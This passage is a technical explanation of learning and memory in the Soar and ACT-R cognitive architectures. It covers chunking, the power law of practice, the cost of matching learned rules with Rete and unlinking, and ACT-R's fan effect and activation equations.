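### How the representation limits what Soar can learn

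Soar could learn one rule that covers every tile only because its working memory represents the board as pairings of tiles and cells. If it represented the board as an array of numbered positions, every learned rule would include tile numbers and positions in its conditions.

Newell and colleagues measured the difference on a harder version of the problem. Hill climbing can fail on the eight puzzle because placing one tile often requires temporarily moving others already in place. Richard Korf had shown that a table of macro-operators avoids this difficulty. A macro-operator is a fixed sequence of moves that brings the next tile into place and restores the earlier ones. Each entry covers one tile and one starting position for that tile, and 35 entries are enough to solve the puzzle from any starting board.

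Soar learned the table by working in two problem spaces, one with operators such as "place the next tile" and one with the ordinary moves. It learned each sequence as a set of rules for choosing moves. Because Soar never examined the tiles that were still to be placed, the rules did not depend on them, and one solution worked for many boards. Sequences could also share rules. With the array representation, 112 rules covered all 35 macro-operators, which would have needed 170 without sharing.

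With the tile-and-cell representation, the table took only 61 rules. These rules also applied to rotated and mirrored groups of tiles, so what Soar learned while placing the 3 in its corner also let it place the 5 in another corner, though nobody had told it that the board was symmetrical. Steier and colleagues add that Soar could learn the whole table in three trials, given the right problems. The drop from 112 to 61 rules was due partly to the representation and partly to a change Newell and colleagues made in how the program tested its progress toward the goal. A person still had to find the better representation, which chunking could not have discovered.

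### The power law of practice

Chunking started out as a theory of how people improve with practice. Psychologists had used the idea of a chunk, a single symbol standing for a pattern of other symbols, to explain why people can remember about the same number of items however complex the items are, and why chess masters can reproduce a position after a brief look. Newell and Rosenbloom applied the idea in 1981 to the power law of practice, which can be written as

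T = B × N^(−α)

where T is the time a task takes on trial N, B is the time on the first trial, and α sets how fast performance improves. If α is 0.5, for example, the time halves whenever the number of trials quadruples. A task that takes 10 seconds at first takes 5 seconds on the 4th trial, 2.5 on the 16th and 1 second on the 100th. Improvement never quite stops, but each further gain takes much more practice.

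Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, modeled the power law of practice with a production system and tested the model on a task that Robert Seibel had given people in 1963. The person faces ten lights with a finger on each of ten buttons. Some of the lights go on, in one of 1,023 possible patterns, and the person presses the matching buttons as quickly as possible. The model learned responses to patterns of lights, and the number of cycles it took per trial fell along a power curve.

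Improvement slows down because small patterns recur more often than large ones. If all 1,023 patterns are equally common, any one light is on in about half the trials, a particular arrangement of five lights turns up about once in 32 trials, and a particular arrangement of all ten turns up only once in 1,023. Rules for small patterns are therefore useful almost at once, while rules for large patterns save more each time they apply but are rarely needed. R1-Soar showed the same trade-off, since the rules that summarized most of an order hardly ever applied to another one.

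In this early model, each chunk consisted of three rules. One encoded the situation, one linked it to a stored result and one decoded the result into a response. The hierarchy of goals was fixed in advance. Soar reduced the three rules to one and created its own substates, so chunking could work on tasks that nobody had broken down beforehand. Steier and colleagues then reproduced the power law for Seibel's task in Soar, using bottom-up chunking and assuming that reaction time corresponds to the number of decision cycles.

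This is limited evidence for chunking, because any process that makes its easiest gains first will produce a curve of roughly this shape. Psychologists have also questioned whether a single power curve fully describes people who change strategy as they learn, which recalls Newell's warning against averaging over methods. *Rule Learning and the Power Law* provides a closer test by comparing a Soar model with 14 people on the same scheduling task. The model matched the general course of learning, and chunking offered an explanation for the scatter around the power curve. But the task was easier for the model than for the people, and the model improved faster.

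One likely reason is that Soar can use a rule as soon as it has learned it once, whereas people usually need repetition. Laird reports that modeling human skill learning closely required changing the architecture so that Soar had to learn a rule several times before using it. ACT-R also requires repeated learning in production compilation, its method of building new rules by merging pairs of rules that fire in succession.

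### When a learned rule is wrong

A Soar chunk is correct if it produces the same result that the substate would have produced. It is overgeneral if it fires in situations where the original reasoning would not have taken place. Steier and colleagues give the example of finding the highest number in a set by comparing each number with the highest so far. The search ends when no numbers are left to compare, which Soar detects from the impasse that follows. Nothing in the original situation corresponds to "no numbers left", so the new rule has no condition for it. If Soar learns from the set 3, 5 and 9 that 9 is the highest, the rule would also match the set 3, 5, 9 and 12 and give the wrong answer.

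In principle, Soar could work out why no more rules had fired and include the reasons as conditions. Steier and colleagues considered this computationally intractable and thought the resulting rules might be slower than the original search. Related problems arise whenever the reasoning depends on something being absent from the substate, because Soar cannot determine why it was absent.

Preferences are another source of error. When Soar traces back from a result, it normally ignores the rules that ranked the operators, because ranking is supposed to affect how quickly Soar finds an answer but not whether the answer is right. Some programs break this assumption. A programmer might give an operator a "worst" preference so that Soar uses it only after all the others have failed, and its result may be valid only because they failed. The learned rule would omit that condition and supply the result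 even when another operator could still succeed.

Older versions of Soar also learned rules that were too narrow, because they replaced identifiers with variables but kept every constant, including numbers. This did not affect the eight puzzle, whose rules ignored the tile numbers, but arithmetic depends on the digits. The *Procedural Knowledge Learning* chapter of the current Soar manual shows a rule that an older version learned while subtracting a number ending in 7 from one with the digits 5, 0, 0. The rule tests for exactly those digits and writes a 3, so it does not apply to 800 − 26, which requires the same borrowing.

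Soar's developers have since rebuilt chunking completely. Laird credits the new method, explanation-based behavior summarization, to work that Assanie published in 2022. The old method kept a record of the values that the rules had matched. The new one also keeps the rules themselves, with their variables and any limits on them, such as "less than 7". It then works out which variables in different rules refer to the same thing:

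- If one rule creates an element and another rule tests it, the variables in the corresponding places are linked and become one variable in the new rule.
- If either rule has a constant in that place, the new rule keeps the constant, because the reasoning depended on it.
- Any limits on a variable carry over to the new rule.

For the subtraction problem, this gives a rule that applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit is less than one, and the one after that is at least one. The rule looks up the required subtraction facts and writes the answer for any digits that meet these conditions. The new version learned 8 rules on the arithmetic task, compared with 1,263 for the older version.

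Some reasoning still does not fit into one rule. If one rule adds two numbers and another accepts the total only if it is below 5, a single Soar rule cannot combine them, because its conditions cannot do addition. Soar then keeps the particular numbers, so the learned rule is correct but applies only to them. Soar can also still learn overgeneral rules. Its manual lists several causes, not all of which have filters to catch them. The option to include the reasons for ranking operators is off by default, as is chunking itself. Laird reports that the analysis takes little time compared with what it saves.

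If Soar traces back from a result and finds that it picked an operator at random or by learned numerical values, it does not learn a rule. The same substate might have ended differently, and a rule based on one run would make that run's choice permanent. Laird plans to allow these rules once enough experience shows that they are very likely to be right.

### What Soar added to chunking

Soar's developers originally wanted as few mechanisms as possible. According to the *Introduction* to the Soar manual, chunking and a single memory for rules proved insufficient when they applied Soar to diverse tasks in complex environments. Soar now also has reinforcement learning, semantic memory and episodic memory.

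Reinforcement learning deals with choices that Soar can judge only by how they turn out. Some evaluation rules attach a number to an operator, which represents the reward Soar expects from selecting it in that situation. If several such rules match, Soar adds their numbers together. After applying the operator, it adjusts them:

new value = old value + rate × (reward + discount × value of the next operator − old value)

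Suppose a robot is approaching an object, and moving forward fast at this distance has a value of 0.5. The move brings no immediate reward, but the next operator has a value of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the move's value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.531. Over repeated attempts, the reward for picking up the object also affects the values of earlier moves.

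Soar uses numeric preferences only when the other preferences do not settle the choice. A programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and the robot will avoid collisions from the start instead of having to learn from them. Chunking can also supply the initial numbers. If Soar evaluates an operator by planning in a substate, it can store the estimate as a rule with a number, which later experience adjusts.

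Semantic memory stores general facts, which Soar could previously learn only indirectly, by chunking. If Soar simply recorded an object it saw, the object became a condition of the new rule, so the rule could recall the object only when it was already present. In the work that Steier and colleagues describe, Soar instead had to build its own copy of the object from familiar parts, so that the object became part of the rule's action. This worked for small recognition and recall tasks.

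An agent can store a fact directly in semantic memory. To retrieve one, its rules put a partial description, such as a room with a trash can, in a buffer, and Soar returns the best match. When several facts fit, Soar uses a method taken from ACT-R to favor those the agent has used recently or often and those connected to what is in working memory. For example, an agent thinking about canoeing is more likely to retrieve the riverside meaning of "bank". Soar does not yet learn semantic facts automatically, so the agent has to store them deliberately or a programmer has to load them from an existing database.

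Episodic memory, by contrast, records automatically. At the end of each decision, Soar saves a snapshot of the top state, keeping only what has changed since the last one. In Laird's example, to say when you last saw your mother's sister, you use semantic memory to identify her and episodic memory to recall the occasion. An agent can also step forward or backward from a retrieved episode, for instance, to see what led to a mistake. Retrieving old episodes gradually takes more computation as the record grows.

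Chunking can turn what these memories return into rules. An agent that learns from instructions can store them in semantic memory, recall them in a substate and carry them out. The resulting chunk lets the agent perform the step without recalling the instructions again. But the recalled instructions do not become conditions of the new rule, so the rule can easily be overgeneral unless the programmer makes the substate's rules test the matching parts of the actual situation. Soar must also match every new rule on every cycle, and some rules take more time to match than they save.

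## The cost of matching learned rules

A learned rule saves Soar steps but can make every later step slower. If learning cuts the number of steps to a sixth but makes each step ten times slower, the task takes longer overall. Steven Minton, who worked on a rule-learning program called Prodigy, described this in 1988 as the utility problem. Prodigy dealt with it by discarding many of the rules it had learned.

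A system can slow down because one learned rule takes an extreme amount of computation to match, or because it has a great many rules that each take only a little. Both problems depend on how the matcher works.

### The Rete algorithm

Firing a rule usually changes only a few triples, so comparing every rule with all of working memory on every cycle would mostly repeat the previous cycle's work. Charles Forgy's Rete algorithm, best known from a 1982 article, stores match results and updates them only when working memory changes. Soar and OPS5 both use it. Doorenbos's *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995) explains the algorithm in detail.

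A small rule from Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, is enough to show how it works. The rule finds paths of two links:

- if the current position is *x*,
- and *x* connects to *z*,
- and *z* connects to *y*,
- then report a path of length two from *x* to *y*.

Suppose working memory contains five links:

```
B → C → A
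B → D → A
B → E
```

One part of the Rete network tests triples one at a time for fixed features, such as whether a triple describes a link. It puts all five links into a single store, which serves both the second and the third condition. The other part consists of join nodes, which combine triples and check that each variable has the same value throughout. The network stores every combination that satisfies the first few conditions of a rule. These combinations are partial matches, and when the current position becomes B, Rete creates six of them, counting the complete ones:

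| Conditions satisfied | Combinations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| first | B | 1 |
| first two | B–C, B–D, B–E | 3 |
| all three | B–C–A, B–D–A | 2 |

If someone now adds a link from E to A, Rete compares it with the stored combinations, finds B–E, and completes the path B–E–A without having to find the other two paths again. Rete also saves work when rules begin with the same conditions. A rule for paths of three links could use the same nodes for its first three conditions and need a new join node only for its fourth.

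### How one rule becomes expensive

Rete finds every way a rule can match, and the system's knowledge cannot guide or stop this search. Tambe and colleagues found that match time is roughly proportional to the number of partial matches, so a rule that produces many of them is slow to match.

They illustrate this with a grid in which every point connects to its four neighbors. Soar has to reach a point four links away. At each step it considers four moves, which takes four partial matches, or 16 for the whole trip. From this it learns a rule, which is roughly to prefer the first link on any four-link path from the current point to the goal. The rule is very general, since it applies to any two points four links apart. But to match it, Rete has to trace every path of up to four links from the current point, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step.

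Most of this work is useless, because the 256 complete paths lead to only 25 different points and Soar needs just one path to one of them. The number of partial and complete paths also grows quickly, to 5,460 for paths of six links and to 4,680 for paths of four links on a grid where each point has eight neighbors.

Before learning, Soar searched for the path with its operators, and any knowledge about which way to go could shorten the search. The learned rule moves the search into the matcher, where that knowledge has no effect.

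Tambe and colleagues measured the result on eight small tasks, each run before and after learning. They counted the actions that Soar's rules carried out and timed the matching:

| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Slowdown in matching per action | Overall gain in match speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6× | 1.1× | 10.3× |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1× | 1.8× | 5.2× |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2× | 1.2× | 5.2× |
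| Farmer crossing a river | 14 | 11.1× | 2.2× | 5.0× |
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 6.5× | 7× | 0.99× |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5× | 17× | 0.85× |
| Two queens on a 3 × 3 board | 3 | 5.2× | 17× | 0.32× |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6× | 25× | 0.25× |

Learning cut the number of actions in every task by a factor of 5 to 14. But matching took four times as long on the magic square after Soar had learned just five rules, while on syllogisms it became ten times faster. Most early studies of chunking counted only steps, which would have made the two tasks look like similar successes.

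These figures understate how bad the expensive rules can be, because Tambe and colleagues had shrunk the four problem tasks to keep them from becoming intractable after learning, which is why the queens puzzle has only two queens. But these were the only four such cases among several dozen Soar tasks, though three more turned up soon afterward. Expensive rules were therefore uncommon, but a system meant to run unsupervised cannot rely on a programmer to notice them.

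### Why a better matcher is not enough

Matching even one rule is NP-hard in the worst case. Working memory can describe any network of points and links, and a rule's conditions can describe a smaller network with variables for its points. The rule matches if the smaller network occurs somewhere in the larger one. Deciding this is the subgraph isomorphism problem, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Adding processors does not help for long, because an exponential search soon exceeds the capacity of any machine.

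The amount of work Rete does depends on the order of a rule's conditions, since a condition that rules out many combinations saves more work if it comes early. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program that found the best order for each learned rule. It made matching per action two to three times faster in the four problem tasks, but matching there was still slower than in the other tasks. The program took up to an hour to order the conditions of a single rule.

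A system could instead discard rules that are slow to match, as Prodigy did, or stop matching a rule after a time limit. Tambe and colleagues rejected both options, arguing that any fixed procedure for judging rules will sometimes be wrong, and that a time limit might cut off a rule that controls an external device at a critical moment. These objections reflect how Soar's designers thought an architecture should work, and Tambe and colleagues did not test the rejected methods against their own remedy.

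### One value per attribute

Partial matches multiply only where an attribute can have several values. On the grid, each point has four values for the attribute "connected", so every condition that tests it multiplies the count by four. Tambe and colleagues proposed allowing only one value per attribute. A grid point then has the separate attributes "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the rule that Soar learns describes a specific route, such as up, right, up, right. Matching this rule takes only four partial matches. Under this restriction, a rule never has more partial matches than conditions.

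The learned rules become less general, however, so Soar needs 25 of them to cover every point that the original rule could reach. Even so, matching all 25 takes about 100 partial matches, compared with 340 for the original rule. For paths of six links, the learned rules take 294 partial matches and the original rule takes 5,460.

Sets also become harder to represent. A state cannot have three blocks as values of the attribute "block". It has to point to one block, which points to the next, and Soar must step through the list with operators until it has learned rules that do this directly. The eight-puzzle program described earlier also breaks the restriction, because its state has nine values for the attribute "binding". Its replacement describes the board by what lies above, below and beside each cell, so a rule learned for moving a tile up does not apply to moving one left. Tambe and colleagues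 calculated that it would take 60 rules of this kind to replace five general ones. If the rules named every tile and position, about eight million would be needed.

The restricted programs were still faster. These are run times after learning, with enough training for both versions to cover the same situations:

| Task | Several values allowed: rules learned | Time (seconds) | One value: rules learned | Time (seconds) |
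|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 34.6 | 86 | 8.9 |
| Grid | 17 | 12.7 | 142 | 3.1 |
| Magic square | 5 | 18.7 | 5 | 2.7 |

This comparison leaves out the time spent learning the extra rules. Tambe and colleagues therefore also ran both versions of the eight puzzle on 20 random problems with learning on throughout. The restricted version needed more decisions but was faster on every problem.

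The restriction does not always reduce matching. If the links form a tree, only one path leads to each endpoint, so the general rule does no unnecessary matching. A restricted system that needed every endpoint would have to learn a rule for each one and would do the same amount of matching in total. The amount would at least rise gradually, whereas the general rule requires it all at once.

The restriction causes programmers more trouble in some programs than in others. Converting a version of R1-Soar with about 450 rules took two days instead of the expected week or two, mainly because the program used only four sets. The restriction never became compulsory in Soar, and programmers can still give an attribute several values.

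### A hundred thousand cheap rules

The restriction limits the computation needed to match each rule but increases the number of rules. In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell studied what happens as rules accumulate in Dispatcher-Soar, a program that queries a database to work out how to get messages to the right people in an organization. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems, at a steady rate of about one rule every six decisions.

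The researchers expected matching to become harder as more rules were learned, but the number of partial matches per decision did not rise. The time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 rules learned, and they could not explain why.

Doorenbos continued the work with larger rule sets. By 1993 the dispatching program had learned 113,938 rules, which *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) described as more than any earlier AI system had learned. Doorenbos's 1995 thesis covers seven Soar programs, written by several people for their own research, that each learned more than 100,000 rules. With ordinary Rete, match time in all seven rose in proportion to the number of rules, so it was about ten times higher at 100,000 rules than at 10,000.

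Earlier research had suggested that this would not happen. In hand-written systems of up to about a thousand rules, a change to working memory affected only 20 to 30 rules, regardless of the total. Doorenbos attributes this to programmers dividing a problem into small parts and writing a few rules for each. Learned rules do not fall into such clusters. In the seven programs, a change affected about 10,000 rules on average once the total reached 100,000.

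Rete avoids part of this work by letting rules share nodes. With 100,000 rules, sharing reduced the number of partial matches by a factor of 450 to 1,000. But rules can share nodes only for the conditions they have in common at the start, and their conditions have to differ at some point.

Suppose a program classifies objects by six features with ten possible values each, and has learned a rule for each of the million combinations. Each rule tests the sixth feature last. When the fact that the sixth feature has value 2 enters working memory, Rete sends it to 100,000 join nodes, one for each rule that ends with this test. Each node then checks for partial matches of the first five features. Only one combination of those features fits the object, so 99,999 of the nodes find no match.

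Doorenbos calls these null activations. Each takes only a few machine instructions, but their number grows with the number of rules until they account for most of the match time. They create no partial matches, which probably explains why match time rose in the 1992 study while the number of partial matches stayed flat.

### Unlinking

Doorenbos's solution was to disconnect join nodes that cannot produce a match. A join node has two inputs, a store of partial matches and a store of single triples. While its store of partial matches is empty, the modified algorithm removes the node from the list of nodes that receive new triples. It restores the node when a partial match arrives. In the classification example, a new value for the sixth feature then goes to one node instead of 100,000. Rete still finds the same matches, because a node with an empty input cannot produce any.

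Partial matches can also cause wasted work at join nodes. One of the seven programs, Assembler, models a person putting parts into circuit boards, and it learns rules for particular slots. These rules start with the same conditions and then each test for a different slot, so a single partial match goes to a join node for every slot the program has ever dealt with. Most of those slots are not in working memory at the time, so the algorithm disconnects their join nodes from the store of partial matches until the relevant triple appears.

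The two kinds of unlinking can conflict. If both inputs of a node are empty and Rete disconnects it from both, nothing can reach the node again, and the program will miss matches. The node must therefore stay connected to one input, and Doorenbos's rule keeps it connected to whichever became empty first. Doorenbos proved that, apart from a possible one-time overhead at the start, no other way of combining the two kinds of unlinking produces fewer null activations. In theory, null activations can still slow matching by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of join nodes. In six of the seven programs, they averaged less than one per change to working memory.

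With 100,000 rules, the new algorithm matched between 44 and 225 times faster than ordinary Rete. The steady rise in match time disappeared in six of the seven programs, and one of those learned more than a million rules without a significant increase. The exception was SCA-Random, which learns categories from examples. It examines a different random selection of features each time, so its rules share fewer nodes and more of the matching is necessary.

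Doorenbos also measured whether learning paid off overall by timing each program on a set of test problems before and after it had learned its rules:

| Program | Task | Effect of learning with ordinary Rete | Effect of learning with unlinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | assembling circuit boards | 2.0× slower | 4.3× faster |
| Dispatcher | routing messages | 1.4× slower | 3.4× faster |
| Merle | scheduling a windshield factory | 11× slower | 1.5× faster |
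| Sched | scheduling jobs on two machines | 16× slower | 1.3× faster |
| SCA-Fixed | learning categories | 49× slower | 1.2× slower |
| SCA-Random | learning categories | 40× slower | 2.1× slower |
| Radar | classifying aircraft | 40× slower | 4.7× slower |

The first four programs learn in order to work faster, and with unlinking they did, although Assembler was tested on boards it had already assembled during training. The other three learn to classify more accurately, so some loss of speed may be acceptable. The gains of 1.3 to 4.3 are modest for 100,000 rules. Still, improving the matcher alone turned a loss into a gain in four programs, so the utility problem described in some earlier reports may have been due as much to the matcher as to the learning method.

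Unlinking does not speed up the learned path rule on the grid, because all 340 of its partial matches are genuine. Doorenbos's work addressed the slowdown from having many rules, but it did not reduce the time needed to match a single bad rule.

### Finding one match at a time

Rules that take a lot of computation to match remain a practical problem for programs that learn by generalizing from examples. Weitekamp (2025) reports in *CORGI* that agents built to learn from a human teacher regularly produce rules with many loosely constrained variables, especially when they wrongly merge two rules that only look related. A rule with five unconstrained variables has ten billion matches among 100 objects, and Rete would need at least 400 gigabytes to store them.

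CORGI avoids storing combinations of more than two objects. For each condition that relates two variables, it keeps a table of which pairs of objects satisfy it. It then picks an object for the last variable and works backward through the tables to build a complete match. If the program needs another match, CORGI continues from where it stopped.

Weitekamp states that updating the tables and finding one match take time and memory proportional to *KN*², where *K* is the number of variables in the rule and *N* is the number of objects in working memory. Listing all the matches can still take exponential time.

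Even the claim about a single match cannot hold for every possible rule unless P = NP, because finding one match is enough to solve the subgraph problem. Suppose six points are linked in a ring and a rule looks for three points that are all linked to each other. No such trio exists, but every point has neighbors, so the tables rule nothing out, and CORGI can discover that there is no match only by trying combinations and failing. This is quick with three variables but may not be with many. The memory bound on the tables holds, and the time bound should hold for rules whose conditions are loose enough, or simple enough in structure, that the backward search rarely fails.

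Weitekamp tested CORGI on one task with a loosely constrained rule. The rule chooses an employee to send Valentine's letters and between one and five different colleagues to receive them, from a working memory of 50 objects. CORGI took at most 2 milliseconds for any number of recipients. Soar 9.6.4 took 3 milliseconds for one recipient, 800 milliseconds for two and 665 seconds for three. Weitekamp stopped Soar's four-recipient run after ten hours. OPS5 took 2 seconds for three recipients and ran out of memory with four.

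The task was designed to expose Rete's weakness, and the test covered only the first match cycle. Rete's advantage comes in later cycles, when little has changed and it can reuse stored results, so the test does not show how the two compare over a full run.

CORGI also suits architectures that fire one match per cycle better than it suits Soar. They can stop after finding a good match, but Soar fires every match of every rule and would still have to list them all. The practical solution in Soar is to replace a rule that picks five objects at once with a sequence of choices that each pick one. Like the restriction to one value per attribute, this moves the search out of the matcher and back into Soar's decisions, where other rules can guide it.

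## How ACT-R recalls a fact

ACT-R keeps facts in declarative memory, apart from its rules. When Soar stored facts as rules, it recalled a sum by firing a rule, which either matched or did not. In ACT-R, the time it takes to recall a fact depends on how often and how recently the system has used it, and on what else the system is dealing with at the time. Recall can also fail or bring back the wrong fact. Anderson based much of this theory of recall on the fan effect: the more facts people have learned about something, the longer they take to recognize any one of them.

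### The hippie in the park

In 1974 Anderson had people memorize 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and "A lawyer is in the store". Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three sentences, a number Anderson calls its fan. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes how participants answered questions such as "Who is in the park?" until they made no mistakes. They then saw one sentence at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether they had studied it. The unstudied sentences recombined the same people and places, so nobody could reject one just because a word was unfamiliar.

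ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a chapter of the tutorial for the software, gives the average times in seconds for the studied sentences:

| | Person in 1 sentence | Person in 2 | Person in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location in 1 sentence | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 |
| Location in 2 | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 |
| Location in 3 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 |

The lawyer and the store each appeared once, so their sentence is in the fastest group. The hippie and the park each appeared three times, so theirs is in the slowest group, about a quarter of a second slower. Rejecting an unstudied sentence took about a tenth of a second longer on average than recognizing a studied one, and also tended to take longer when its words had appeared in more sentences. People rarely made errors and usually corrected them at once, so the delay did not come from forgetting the material.

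Anderson found the same pattern with other materials. People took longer to recognize a drawn face if its hair or mouth also appeared in other faces they had studied. Anderson and Clayton Lewis also taught people invented facts about famous figures, such as that Napoleon was a singer. The more invented facts people learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm facts they had known for years, such as that George Washington crossed the Delaware.

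### Memory chunks and buffers

ACT-R stores each studied sentence as a memory chunk with named slots:

```
sentence P1
  relation:  in
  person:    hippie
  location:  park
  state:     studied
```

The values "hippie" and "park" are themselves chunks, so every sentence about a hippie points to the same one.

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes how ACT-R's rules get access to a chunk in declarative memory. ACT-R has separate modules for vision, the hands, declarative memory and the current goal, which all work at the same time. Each module exchanges information with the rules through a buffer that holds a single chunk. Rules can test and change only the buffers, which together serve the same purpose as Soar's working memory. The declarative module may compare thousands of chunks in parallel, but it puts only one in its retrieval buffer, and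 rules can respond only to that one.

To judge a sentence, the tutorial's model first reads the person and the location and places both in the goal buffer. These rules, simplified from the tutorial, do the rest:

- *Request*: if the goal contains a person and a location, ask declarative memory for a studied sentence about that person.
- *Yes*: if the sentence in the retrieval buffer has the same person and location as the goal, press the "yes" key.
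- *No*: if the person or the location differs, press the "no" key.

In half the runs, the model requests a sentence about the location instead. It never searches for the person and location together, because an unstudied sentence would then match nothing. A failed search takes a fixed time in ACT-R, so the model would take equally long to reject every unstudied sentence, whereas people slow down as the number of related facts grows. When the model searches by person, it recalls a sentence about that person and checks whether the location matches.

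In 1983, Anderson explained the rejections differently. He proposed that people waited a set time for the activation spreading from the two words to meet at a stored fact, and answered "no" if it had not. They had to wait longer for words with more facts attached. Both explanations fit the slower rejections, so the fan effect alone is not enough to tell which process produces it.

### The activation equations

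The request may match several chunks, and ACT-R returns the one with the highest activation. Part of a chunk's activation depends on how often and how recently the system has used it. This is the base level, *B*:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here *n* is the number of past uses, each *t* is the time in seconds since one of them, *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose ACT-R used a fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. They add up to 0.448, which gives a base level of about −0.80. The latest use supplies 70% of the sum. If the fact then goes unused for another 1,000 seconds, the sum falls to 0.084 and the base level to −2.48. Frequent use can make up for age. Twenty uses 2,000 seconds ago also give a base level of about −0.80. Soar later adopted this calculation for its semantic memory.

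The rest of the activation comes from the current situation:

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + ε

*A* is the chunk's total activation. Each numbered pair belongs to one cue, which is an item in the goal buffer such as "hippie" or "park". *W* is the share of attention the cue receives. The shares normally add up to 1, so two cues get 0.5 each. The last term, *ε*, is noise, a random amount that varies from one recall to the next. *S* with a number is the strength of the link between that cue and the chunk. It is zero if the chunk does not contain the cue, and otherwise it is

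Sⱼ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

where *j* is the number of the cue, fanⱼ is the number of facts that contain it, and plain *S* is a constant that modelers usually set between 1.5 and 2. A cue that occurs in many facts therefore adds less activation to each of them.

Activation determines how long recall takes:

T = F × e^(−A)

*T* is the recall time in seconds and *F* is a scaling constant. If the hippie and the park each occur in only one fact, the two cues add 0.5 × S + 0.5 × S = S to the activation. If each occurs in three facts, they add S − ln 3. Activation is lower by ln 3, so recall takes e^(ln 3) = 3 times as long. With two equally weighted cues, recall time is proportional to the square root of the product of their fans.

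The software counts slightly differently. It adds one to each fan because it treats a cue as also linked to itself, so going from one fact to three raises the fan from 2 to 4, and recall time doubles instead of tripling. The tutorial's model sets *F* to 0.63, *S* to 1.6, and the base level and noise to zero, which gives these times in seconds:

| Step | Lawyer in the store | Hippie in the park |
|---|---|---|
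| Read both words | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Fire the rule that requests a sentence | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Recall the sentence | 0.254 | 0.509 |
| Choose the answer and press the key | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Total | 1.084 | 1.339 |
| People's average for such sentences | 1.111 | 1.357 |

People slow down by only about a fifth because most of the response time is spent on things other than recall. The model also explains why rejecting an unstudied sentence takes longer. "The giant is in the bank" activates stored sentences about giants and about the bank, but no stored sentence gets activation from both cues.

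Over all conditions, the model's times correlate with participants' at 0.864 and differ from them by 0.049 seconds on average. Only *F* and *S* were adjusted to the data. The model treats people and locations alike, so it predicts 1.190 seconds whether the person or the location is the one with three facts, but participants took 1.222 and 1.153 seconds respectively.

A 1985 experiment by Peter Pirolli and Anderson is a harder test because it varied both fan and practice. Participants practiced recognizing the same sentences for ten days. They got faster throughout, and eventually recognized high-fan sentences faster than they had recognized low-fan ones at the start, but the fan effect never went away. ACT-R's predictions correlate with the recognition times at 0.986. In ACT-R, practice raises a memory's base level by roughly half the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so recall time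 halves each time the number of repetitions quadruples, which is the power law of practice applied to a single memory.

### Failing to recall and recalling the wrong thing

ACT-R recalls a chunk only if its activation exceeds a threshold. Because of the noise, this is a matter of probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

*P* is the probability of recall, *A* is the activation before noise, *τ* is the threshold, and *s* is the size of the noise, typically about 0.4. If the threshold is −1 and no cues are present, the fact with a base level of −0.80 has a 62% chance of recall. After another 1,000 seconds without use, its chance falls to 2%.

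Noise can also make a wrong chunk the most active one. ACT-R's optional partial matching lets it return a chunk that does not fit the request exactly, but lowers the chunk's activation for each mismatch. In one tutorial run, a model recalling the digits 1 to 9 in order requests the second digit of the middle group, which is 5. With noise, the 5 has an activation of −0.241 and the 6 has 0.465. The 6 loses 0.5 for being in the neighboring position, but the resulting −0.035 is still higher than the 5's activation, so the model answers 6.

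The same mechanism reproduces some of the mistakes of young children. When four-year-olds added 2 and 3, 45% of their answers were 5 and 25% were 4. A model that treats nearby numbers as similar produced 5 in 55% of runs and 4 in 34%. Its most common mistake is the same as the children's, but it makes that mistake somewhat more often than they did.

### Rational analysis

Many other formulas would make old memories fade, but Anderson chose this one because of an argument about what memory is for. In rational analysis, a researcher identifies the problem a mental ability has to solve and the environment it works in, finds the best solution, and predicts that people will behave roughly that way. The "R" in ACT-R refers to this idea.

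*Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) uses rational analysis to argue that forgetting is a sensible way to treat information that is probably no longer useful. A system with a huge store of information cannot keep all of it instantly available, so the best it can do is make available what it is most likely to need. If *p* is the probability that a memory is needed now, *G* the gain from recalling it and *C* the cost of considering it, the system should consider its memories from the most to the least likely to be needed and stop when *C* exceeds *p* × *G*.

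The argument predicts that the chance of needing a piece of information in the environment depends on its past use in the same way that human memory does. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much less effort it took to relearn a list after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler showed that these savings in effort fell as a power function of the delay, with an exponent of −0.126. An exponential function, in which memory loses a fixed share of what remains in each unit of time, fitted badly because the share Ebbinghaus lost shrank as time passed.

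Anderson and Schooler then looked for this pattern in three records of everyday information. The first two were *New York Times* headlines and adults' speech to young children, and they treated each word as one whose meaning the reader or listener had to recall. The third was Anderson's e-mail from March 1985 to December 1989, in which each message required recalling something about its sender. For each record, they calculated how the chance of a word or sender reappearing depended on its earlier appearances.

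Anderson and Schooler found that the more often and the more recently an item had appeared in sources such as newspaper headlines, the more likely it was to appear again. This probability followed the same kinds of curves as memory performance. ACT-R's base level is modeled on this result and is meant to track the logarithm of the odds that the system will need a chunk. If the probability of needing it is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*).

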